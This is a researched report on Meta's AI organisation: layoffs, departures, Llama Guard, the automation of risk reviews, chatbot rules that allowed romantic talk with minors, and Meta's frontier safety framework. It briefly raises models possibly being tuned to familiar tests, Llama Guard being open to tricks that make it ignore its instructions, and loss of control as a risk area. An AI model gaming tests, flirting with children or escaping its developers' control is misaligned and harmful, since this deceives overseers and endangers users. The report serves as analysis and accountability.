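The index's scale had evidently changed, so the falling scores do not mean that Meta's models got worse. Anthropic's scores also fell, from above 62 for Opus 5 in September to 58 for the newer Opus 5.5, which led in October. Meta's rank is more informative than its score. It was third in September and close to the top in mid-October, but after Artificial Analysis (2026) overhauled the index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 came next with 50.

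The figures don't establish why Meta dropped back. Given what Meta did with Llama 4, it is natural to suspect that its models were better at familiar tests than at new ones. Under the new rules, 60% of the index came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train their models to pass. But the overhaul also replaced several coding and science tests, and Meta's models may simply be weaker at the new ones. The two scores are also for different models, Muse Wonder Full in October and Muse Wonder in November. Only subscribers to Meta's coding tool could use Muse Wonder Full.

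Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) tests this suspicion by comparing the models' scores on the kinds of task Meta had trained them for with their scores on tasks it had not targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. This is the right kind of test, but Meta chose both sets of tasks, so it would be more convincing if an outsider repeated it.

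Meta's clearest success was a cheap model, Muse Ember, released on 9 November. It matched Claude Haiku 5.5 with a score of 36 and cost $0.14 per test task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku and $6.95 for Muse Wonder. Ember has less factual knowledge than similar models and declined to answer 64% of the questions on a knowledge test, but it made up answers half as often as Haiku.

Low costs matter a great deal to Meta because it gives its products away. If each of its 3.58 billion daily users gave Ember one such task a day, it would cost about $500 million a day at these rates, close to Meta's entire daily revenue. With Muse Wonder, it would cost about $25 billion a day. Most chatbot questions are much easier than these tasks, and Meta doesn't pay its own list prices, but it still can't offer everyone its best model for free.

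Press accounts of Wang's first year were cautiously positive. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model yet, but also described criticism of Wang's inexperience and difficult internal politics. In March 2026 Meta added to the August 2025 structure by creating another AI engineering group, which reported to Bosworth and worked alongside MSL. Kahn wrote that many people took this as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on Wang. Andrew Tulloch, a prominent researcher who had reportedly turned down a $1.5 billion offer before joining, decided to leave in September 2026 after waiting for the Muse launch.

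It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reorganisation. Meta also hired dozens of leading researchers and expected to spend up to $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and hiring. With those researchers and that spending, it might have built a much better model under almost any structure.

FAIR's part in the improvement is even less clear. In its launch post for Muse Spark, Meta credited better model design, training methods and data selection. FAIR was supposed to supply these kinds of improvement, but the post did not mention the lab.

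## The October 2025 layoffs and the departures that followed

Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from MSL on 22 October 2025, about two months after FAIR became the division's "innovation engine". MSL employed around 3,000 people at the time, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of a New York Times report, so the cuts eliminated about one job in five.

### What Meta cut

Meta cut jobs in three of MSL's four parts: FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams. TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid new recruits worked, lost no jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Bloomberg's reporters had seen the internal memo. Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that Meta confirmed the cuts the same day and was still hiring for its superintelligence lab.

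Wang encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs at Meta. The company said it was helping most of them find one through a faster hiring process with its own recruiters, according to Particle's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in Superintelligence Lab to Speed Decisions*. The figure of 600 counts jobs cut in MSL, so the number of people who left Meta may be much smaller. Staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa learned only that Meta would consult them, so the total there wasn't final either. This matters for FAIR because its researchers in Paris had started Llama.

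### Wang's reasons

Wang wrote in the memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person who stayed would be "more load-bearing". The New York Times attributed the layoffs to Meta hiring too many AI staff over the previous three years.

Saving money was probably not the main aim. If each of the 600 jobs cost Meta $500,000 a year, cutting them all would save $300 million a year. Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up* reports that in July Meta forecast total spending of $114 billion to $118 billion for 2025, so the saving would be about 0.3% of the forecast.

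Wang's reasoning fits the exemption of TBD Lab, which had only about 100 researchers even by June 2026, according to Ars Technica, and so had fewer conversations to cut. His reasoning fits less well with who lost their jobs elsewhere. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* quoted a new graduate who had started on 18 August, nine weeks before the layoffs. If MSL was already overstaffed, it is odd that Meta was still adding junior researchers that summer, so either the decision came quickly or the people hiring didn't know about it.

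The exemption also reflected TBD Lab's standing in the company. Its researchers work in a part of Meta's headquarters that requires a special badge, and Ars Technica reported that other employees have occasionally tried to sneak in. Zuckerberg and Wang have offices inside. In FAIR's early years, its team sat next to Zuckerberg.

Meta cut jobs in its product teams as well as in research, so the layoffs were not simply a shift from research to apps. It protected the group training its largest models. According to Ars Technica, Wang wanted to put better models first, while some other executives were more concerned with releasing AI products quickly.

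### How many of the 600 worked at FAIR?

Meta did not break down the cuts by team, and news accounts differ. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* first attributed all of the roughly 600 job cuts to FAIR, then added that the product and infrastructure teams were also affected. Only the second version agrees with other reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025), which reported cuts across three teams.

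FAIR had about 1,000 staff in April 2025, according to the Financial Times. If it was still that size in October, and the 600 job cuts fell evenly on the roughly 2,900 people outside TBD Lab, FAIR would have lost about 200 jobs (600 × 1,000 ÷ 2,900). The real number could be well above or below 200, because FAIR had lost researchers since April and gained some of the Llama 4 staff in August, and Wang had no particular reason to cut evenly. But FAIR almost certainly did not lose 600 people.

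### The researchers who lost their jobs

The best-known researcher laid off was Tian Yuandong, a FAIR research director who later blamed conflicts in the group on a shortage of computing power. He wrote online that he and several members of his team were affected. According to the certification company AI CERTs, his group had worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until Meta moved it to emergency debugging for Llama 4. The AI CERTs page is a weak source with a muddled chronology, though Tian's complaint about computing power is consistent with it. If its account is right, his group gave up its research to help fix a model that FAIR had not built, and several members then lost their jobs in the shake-up after the model failed.

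Jiaxun Cui had joined Meta only months before the layoffs, with a recommendation letter from Tian, to work on reinforcement learning, but never got to do that research. According to Longport, Tian publicly apologised for the recommendation after the layoffs and described Cui's time at Meta as "endless departmental restructuring". Cui compared the company's behaviour to *Squid Game*, the television series in which losing contestants die.

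Cui's case shows what repeated reorganisations can cost. Meta paid to recruit a specialist, did not use that expertise, and then paid again to end the job. The case is similar to that of the intern in Ali and colleagues' study who had three bosses in three months, except that Cui worked on ordinary AI research.

### Did the cut remove safety research?

Neither Tian nor Cui seems to have worked mainly on safety, and the reports don't list a safety group among the teams that lost people. AI companies use reinforcement learning both to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to make them better at maths and coding, and nothing suggests that Tian's group worked on refusals. On this evidence, Meta mainly cut general research, product development and infrastructure.

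However, this evidence covers only two named researchers and an anonymous graduate out of 600 people. They are probably unrepresentative, since well-known researchers get more attention when they post about losing a job.

Meta's structure also made it hard for outsiders to see whether safety staff were among the 600. RAI's former staff and the "Trust" team had gone into product and infrastructure units, which the October cuts hit, so any of them who were still there were at risk. When Meta broke up RAI, reporters could name the team and estimate its size. If Meta had cut 15 fairness specialists from a product team in October 2025, they would have been 15 of the 600 and probably nobody outside would have noticed. This is a cost of embedding that its supporters rarely discuss. (Meta's separate risk division, which was also losing jobs that week, is easier to follow because it had a name of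 its own.)

The layoffs probably harmed some kinds of safety work more than others. They spared any testing or alignment work inside TBD Lab. Work on the harms of existing products may have suffered, but there is no way to tell how much. Open research most likely lost something, because FAIR had produced tools such as Stable Signature and now had fewer people to develop new ones, but research that was never done is hard to measure.

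### LeCun's departure

On 11 November 2025, less than three weeks after the layoffs, the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to start a company, according to Fortune (2025). The layoffs probably didn't cause his decision, though they may have made it easier to leave. In September, when the disputes were about the new publication review and Zhao's appointment, he had already been talking about giving up his post.

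The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarised a long, angry account that LeCun later gave the Financial Times, and took its title from his comment on having Wang as his boss. LeCun called Wang young and inexperienced, and said he had no research background and didn't know what attracts researchers or drives them away. He conceded that Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know". Russ Salakhutdinov, Meta's former vice president of AI research, used nearly the same phrase as praise, and told the Financial Times that Wang was willing to listen. Both men seem to think Wang had a lot to learn about research, but only Salakhutdinov seems to think this was manageable.

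LeCun's deeper disagreement with Meta was scientific. He considers large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and he described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". He suspected that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop criticizing LLMs in public. Staying had become "politically difficult" for him.

LeCun is a good source on working as a senior scientist under Wang, but a weaker one on why Llama 4 failed, because he has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His claim that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 is more useful. It would explain why Meta broke up AGI Foundations and brought in outsiders, and it suggests that FAIR was affected by a reaction to another group's failure.

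Meta has mostly responded publicly by defending Wang. In a statement to the Financial Times in June 2026, it said that "Alex's record speaks for itself" and credited him with helping to build one of the industry's strongest research teams.

A better defence of Meta is that it was trying to catch up in language models while its most famous scientist, Yann LeCun, was telling the world that they were a dead end. Few companies would tolerate that for long. Language models have kept improving since he left, which makes Meta's choice look more sensible, although it doesn't prove that they will reach superintelligence or that world models won't. But Meta was rich enough to pursue both language models and world models. It could have given LeCun a budget and a manager he respected, and left Wang to build Muse.

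LeCun and Meta parted on friendlier terms than the interview suggests. In his public farewell in November, LeCun thanked Zuckerberg and other executives for supporting his research and said that Meta would be a partner of the new company. A partnership could let Meta use some of his ideas without employing him, which may have suited them both.

### AMI Labs

LeCun named the Paris-based company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, after the term he had tried to promote at Meta. He became executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive. LeCun told the Financial Times that he was too disorganised and too old for the daily work.

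In December 2025 AMI hoped to raise €500 million, according to Fortune (2025). The following March, when it was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. The round was the largest first funding round any European company had raised, according to Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun's AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before their investment. They therefore received roughly 23% of the company (1.03 ÷ 4.53). The investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Meta was not among those Bloomberg named.

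AMI's approach uses V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta that learns how the physical world works from video and spatial data. Futurum Group reported that the founding team drew heavily on Meta's AI research organisation. Saining Xie is AMI's chief science officer, and Pascale Fung is its chief research and innovation officer. Outside investors are now funding the next stage of work that Meta supported for years with its advertising profits.

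AMI announced that its systems would be "controllable and safe", according to The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026). This goal fits LeCun's earlier proposal for AI that plans within built-in guardrails. He expected early "baby" versions of the systems within about a year and full-scale ones a few years later.

In Fortune, Oreskovic (2026) presented the funding round as a bet against language models. The round also suggests that long-term research can attract funding without a very profitable parent company. AMI's investors accepted a first year of pure research, with products years away. They invested less than Meta spent on research and development in an average week of 2025. Meta could easily have paid for the same programme, so cost cannot be what ended it there. It is not yet clear whether venture investors will stay patient for nearly twelve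 years, as Meta did.

### FAIR under Rob Fergus

FAIR continued after LeCun left. Meta had appointed Rob Fergus to run the lab in 2025, after Pineau resigned. Fergus had worked at Meta before and returned from Google DeepMind, where he was a research director, according to Briefly's *Meta taps former Google DeepMind director to lead its AI research lab*. He was still leading long-term research at Meta in August 2026, according to a profile by AI Engineer. It is unclear how many people work for him.

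The lab still shares papers, code and models. Its best-known recent projects are about seeing and acting in the physical world:

- V-JEPA 2 learns from video to predict what will happen next. With a little extra data from robots, a version of it planned the movements of robot arms, which picked up and placed objects without training for those specific tasks.
- Segment Anything marks the outline of any object in a picture. Alta Daily, a fashion app, uses it to cut clothes out of photographs, and had processed more than 20 million images with Meta's technology by 2026.

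Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have used Segment Anything and DINO, another of Meta's open vision models, in robots that assist people, according to Meta's *Reimagining Independence* of July 2026. These examples show that outsiders still benefit from FAIR's openness. They are weaker evidence of the lab's health after the layoffs, because Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 and the first Segment Anything in 2023. Knowing what the remaining staff have started since October 2025 would be more informative. None of the examples is mainly about safety, but the same was true of most of the lab's work in its best years.

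Meta also appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice president of AI research in June 2026, according to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026). Pineau held that title while she led FAIR, so Song may now rank above Fergus, although the exact arrangement is unclear. Song said the next frontier was AI agents that are "economically valuable". That is a reasonable aim for a company, but far from the lab's original promise of open research for everyone's benefit.

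### The company-wide cuts of 2026

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring of 2026, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). It is not known whether FAIR lost anyone. A trade website reported in May that Meta had cut about 600 research jobs. This is unconfirmed, and it may well be a repeat report of the October 2025 cut, which was about the same size.

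A second wave of layoffs could have been worse for some teams. Under a plan called Project OT, Meta considered cutting certain teams by up to 60% and having AI agents do the work, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. In *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, Shanklin (2026) wrote that August that it would have eliminated thousands of jobs. Meta dropped the second wave because the agents didn't perform well enough. Any researchers who would have been cut could be at risk again if the agents improve.

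People also left the group that had been spared from the layoffs. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive whom Wang had recruited, left for OpenAI after seven months, and Tulloch left Meta later, in the autumn. Both chose when to leave, unlike the graduate whose job ended after nine weeks.

The clearest loss of safety staff came a year after the layoffs and was much smaller. In June 2026 Meta hired people from Virtue AI, which had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. Meta let them go four months later. Gold reported that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone attributed their departure to clashing work styles and said MSL was still focused on safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models.

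## Product safety at Meta after the team was gone

When Meta broke up RAI in November 2023, it said the staff would keep working to prevent AI harms after moving to new teams. Public records don't show what each of them did next, so the best way to judge the promise is by what the product teams did. Those teams released good safety tools for other people's chatbots, but Meta also approved rules that let its own chatbots flirt with children.

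### Llama Guard

Less than a month after the breakup, the GenAI group released Llama Guard, a model that checks both what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. It was part of a project called Purple Llama, which also included tests of whether a model writes insecure code. Inan, Upasani and colleagues explained in *Llama Guard* (2023) that older moderation tools applied a fixed policy and did not distinguish between risks from the user and risks from the chatbot. Meta published Llama Guard's weights so developers could run and adapt it themselves.

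Llama Guard is a language model built from the smallest version of Llama 2. It receives a list of banned categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories that apply. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer falls under criminal planning, even though the question is safe. Developers can make the filter stricter or looser by choosing their own cut-off for the probability behind the verdict.

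To train it, the researchers took opening messages from a dataset made by Anthropic and used one of Meta's own models to generate answers, some helpful and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team labelled the 13,997 pairs, and three-quarters of them went into training. To teach the model to apply only the rules it receives, the researchers took some training examples, deleted the rule that the message broke, and changed the label to "safe".

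Inan and colleagues scored the tool on precision (the share of flagged messages that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that it flags). A stricter filter usually improves recall and worsens precision, so their score summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect tool scores 1. Random guessing would score about 0.48 on the user messages in Meta's own test, because about 48% of them were unsafe.

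| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test, chatbot answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's test | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Meta's test favours Llama Guard, which was trained on examples labelled by the same people using the same categories. OpenAI's test gives OpenAI's tool a similar advantage, yet Llama Guard scored almost as high on it, and scored higher, at 0.872, when its instructions included a few examples. ToxicChat, which uses real conversations with chatbots, is the fairest comparison because none of the three tools had been trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest on ToxicChat, but much lower than it had on Meta's test.

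The original Llama Guard scored lowest on sexual content in user messages, at 0.692, and only 283 of the 13,997 labelled messages were in that category. Its safety training was entirely in English, and Inan and colleagues warned that users might be able to trick it into ignoring its instructions. Meta has since replaced it with newer versions. Llama Guard 3, from July 2024, worked in eight languages, and Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, could also check images.

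Llama Guard is decent evidence that safety work continued inside the GenAI group. The paper's acknowledgements list Esteban Arcaute, RAI's former engineering lead, as one of its executive sponsors. But the group probably started the work before RAI's staff arrived, since labelling 14,000 examples takes time. Meta's promise was also easy to keep in this case, because a free safety filter makes Llama more attractive to developers and doesn't delay Meta's own products or reduce the time people spend on them.

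### The automation of risk reviews

Safety work on Meta's own apps was harder because it could delay a launch. RAI never had the power to do that, but Meta's risk reviewers did. They checked whether a new feature or update might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content, and Meta could not release it to billions of users until they approved it. Current and former employees said a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Meta to carry out privacy reviews.

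In May 2025 two NPR reporters, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, revealed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The internal documents they obtained described a new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them.
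3. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements, and then launches.
4. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods, which are hard to see as low-risk areas.

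There is still a reasonable case for automating reviews. Many updates are minor, and reviewers who spend less time on them can spend more on dangerous ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated work, as long as people oversaw them.

The system's main weakness is that it relies on the product team's answers to a questionnaire. A team that hasn't noticed a risk won't mention it, and the same team usually decides whether to ask for a human review. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, said the tool flags requirements and does not decide on risk, according to CPO Magazine. If so, the product team is left to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

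Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected that risk assessment needs expertise from several disciplines and that AI can't replace this expertise.

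Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly. As with the housing ads, Meta seems to have kept more safeguards where the law required more. In the United States, it evidently thought software could do most of the reviewing the FTC required.

Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reported that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation on 23 October 2025, the day after the layoffs at MSL. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for Meta's products, did not say in his memo how many jobs were cut. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that Meta laid off more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine reported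 that some of them worked on AI safety. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* linked the teams to Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC, under which outsiders audit its privacy programme.

Protti wrote that automation had brought "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". This may be true of routine checks, where human reviewers can be inconsistent. But if the aim was to give experts more time for difficult cases, Meta lost some of the benefit by laying off so many reviewers. Meta could support Protti's claim by publishing its audits, especially figures on how often an expert reviewing the same project found a serious risk that the software had missed.

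### What the chatbot rules allowed

In August 2025, Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed the contents of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used the document to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could tell children they were attractive, and one approved example was an adoring remark about a shirtless eight-year-old's body. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent damaging stories about real people if it added a disclaimer. Yet Meta had assured Senator Markey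 in October 2023 that it was working to reduce bias in its chatbots.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

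The approvals make it hard to believe that this was just an error. The document explicitly permitted romantic conversations and gave several examples, which a busy reviewer would be less likely to miss than a single bad example in 200 pages.

Llama Guard applies whatever rules its users give it, so a filter like it would not have solved the problem. Its own category for sexual content covered explicit statements and encouragement to take part in sex acts, so a chatbot's romantic remarks to a child could fall outside it.

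### The warnings inside Meta

Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to parts of the chatbot plans more than a year earlier. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described these messages, which New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against Meta.

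One employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance, and to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". The following month, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the GenAI group's leaders had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. Meanwhile, staff were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

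The documents cited in the filing include nothing Zuckerberg wrote, and the attorney general chose them to support his case. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said even these documents showed Zuckerberg opposing explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters. Stone was right about those two decisions, but his quoted reply did not address parental controls or romantic chatbots for teenagers.

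### Would a central team have stopped the rules?

The messages weaken the claim that the chatbot rules were approved because nobody was left to notice the danger. Senior staff outside the GenAI group noticed some of it but lost the argument over parental controls. RAI might well have lost too, since it never had a veto. An ethicist did approve the rules, but that was evidently not enough protection. Automated reviews don't explain what happened either, because Meta released the companion chatbots in early 2024, when people still carried out almost all of its risk reviews.

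Nobody can show what a central team would have done, but it might have tested the chatbots as a teenager would use them, or found senior allies before the GenAI group had settled its plans. It might also have published the chatbots' rules, as RAI published system cards for ranking. Publishing them could have made the most difference, because employees pushed for parental controls in early 2024 without success, but Meta deleted the rules' passages about children within two weeks of questions from Reuters.

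The evidence is more damaging to Meta's promise about embedding. Most of RAI's staff had joined the GenAI group, whose leaders turned down parental controls and whose name was on the rules. The former RAI staff may have objected in private, or they may have been working on other things, such as Llama Guard. Either way, their presence in the group did not prevent the rules. Safety specialists needed to be able to appeal to someone who could overrule the product leaders, and in this case the product leaders said they were following Zuckerberg's decision.

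### What Meta and the authorities did next

Politicians responded quickly to the Reuters report. Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation into whether Meta's AI products had harmed children and whether the company had misled regulators, according to the law firm Mintz. In another letter to Meta, published by his office, Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the company had "no regard for child safety". Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to several AI companies and singled out Meta's chatbots, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. The FTC and the Texas attorney general also began investigating Meta and other companies.

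In October 2025 Meta announced the kind of parental controls that its employees had argued for 19 months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would be able to turn off their children's chats with AI characters or block particular ones, and see some information about what their children discussed, but not the full conversations. Meta had still not introduced these controls on 23 January 2026, when it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters in all its apps worldwide in the coming weeks. Meta said it was developing a version for teenagers that would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026). Teenagers would still be able to use Meta's ordinary AI assistant, according to WTOP's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*.

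Legal pressure probably affected the timing. The announcement came the week before a Los Angeles trial over harm to children was due to start and ten days before the New Mexico trial began. Meta's lawyers had also tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of the New Mexico case, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

The New Mexico case was mostly about Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, counting people under 18 who used the platforms because they lacked proper information about the risks. It set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The judge then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment,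 Order, and Decree* (2026) extended its findings on harmful contact between adults and children to sexualised use of Meta's chatbots. The chatbot finding is one short paragraph and cites one expert, Brian Levine.

The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to restrict its chatbots, among other safety measures. The order will last five years, according to KSL NewsRadio. But PBS reported that it protects only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for making the changes, and that the company has said it will appeal.

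Meta then settled with most other states on 26 August 2026, for up to about $17 billion. PPC Land (2026) described hidden like counts, stricter age checks and new limits on teenagers' time on the apps, but no restrictions on chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that the deal left out protections his state had already won (Gioino, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the same day that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026). The states kept the right to pursue some investigations, but the letter from Weiser's office listing them was not attached to the settlement, so it is unclear whether any concern chatbots. About two months after the settlement, nearly every state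 attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

The settlement's age checks could still matter for chatbots, because Meta can only keep teenagers away from AI characters if it knows which users are teenagers. By August 2027, age-checking tools that Meta licenses from other companies must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15.

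An independent auditor with access to internal documents and data will check Meta's compliance and publish a summary of each report. Protti, who had announced the cuts to Meta's own risk reviewers ten months earlier, was one of two executives who signed the settlement for the company. PPC Land expected the first public summary to take more than a year.

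## The safety work Meta rebuilt for its most capable models

In April 2026, six months after laying off staff who reviewed its products for risk, Meta published more than 150 pages of safety tests on Muse Spark, the first model from MSL. Meta mainly tested whether the model could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape its developers' control. The tests had little to do with chatbots that flirt.

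### The two frameworks

Meta was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish plans for handling severe AI risks. Its first plan, the Frontier AI Framework, came out on 3 February 2025. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, carries the date 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark's release. It covers three areas:

- **Chemical and biological risks**, such as a small group with little training making a known weapon, or experts creating a new one.
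- **Cybersecurity**, such as cheap automated attacks on company networks, or scams on a far larger scale than today's.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta added this area in 2026.

Meta's safety work for its most capable models covers a danger only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. This excludes harms that build up slowly, including most of what SAIL and RAI worked on. Meta says other processes deal with those harms.

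For each danger, Meta's staff and outside experts work out how an AI model might help cause it. They test the model without its safeguards and give it one of three risk levels. If the level is too high, they add safeguards and test again before anyone decides whether to release the model.

| Risk level | What the model could do (2026 definition) | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
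| Moderate or lower | Could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Release | Deploy |
| High | Could contribute substantially once released | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Could contribute during development, or make a catastrophe possible in a way safeguards cannot fix | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The last two columns differ less than the wording suggests, though the change looks like a retreat. The 2025 version also let Meta release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the danger, and the new one still requires the risk to come down to moderate. The default has changed from stopping until there is a solution to continuing with one in place. Meta's promise to secure critical-risk models is more worrying, because it applies only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

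Other changes made the framework stricter. In 2025 Meta mainly considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could discount help that an attacker could get elsewhere. Now the model need only be a material factor. The old framework also applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones. Muse Spark trailed its rivals on several important tests, so the old rules might not have covered it. The new rules cover any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, and any that takes at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.

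On balance the second version is probably better. A rule that says "stop" protects nobody if it never applies.

### Who does the work and who decides

MSL's Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team produces the Muse safety reports with an AI security team. This group is Meta's closest known equivalent to RAI since 2023, although it works on the most capable models and sits inside the division that builds them. Meta withholds some of the tests from the people who train the models, so that they can't train a model to pass them.

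The chief AI officer, Wang, and a Director of Alignment and Risk make the main decisions. Either can ask for more tests or safeguards. But Wang supervises the director and must approve any release, so the director can object to a launch but probably can't stop one alone. Meta's finance chief also told Wang that the next model had to work.

He faces some checks. Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance staff took part in the Muse Spark decision, and Meta says it is developing a confidential way for employees to report breaches of the framework. The framework also relies on the company-wide review of new launches, which Meta had been automating.

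In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI and members of their team to add more expertise. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Bo Li and Dawn Song would answer to Nat Friedman, an MSL executive. Sanmi Koyejo would answer to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, which gave the lab a direct connection to AI security. Meta parted ways with the Virtue AI group that October. The team that writes the Muse reports was already working before the group arrived, so the group's departure probably did more harm to Meta's plans for expansion than to its basic testing.

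Meta has also continued some open alignment research. Its Community Alignment dataset, which anyone can download, records which AI answers people prefer in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Meta used it to test whether Muse Spark could adapt to different people's values. The dataset can help researchers study whose preferences a model serves, but it doesn't address deception or loss of control.

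The company also changed how it trains models to be safe. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that earlier models learned how to handle particular situations one at a time, while Muse Spark learned general principles and the reasons behind them. This should help it handle cases nobody anticipated.

### Could Muse Spark help someone make a weapon?

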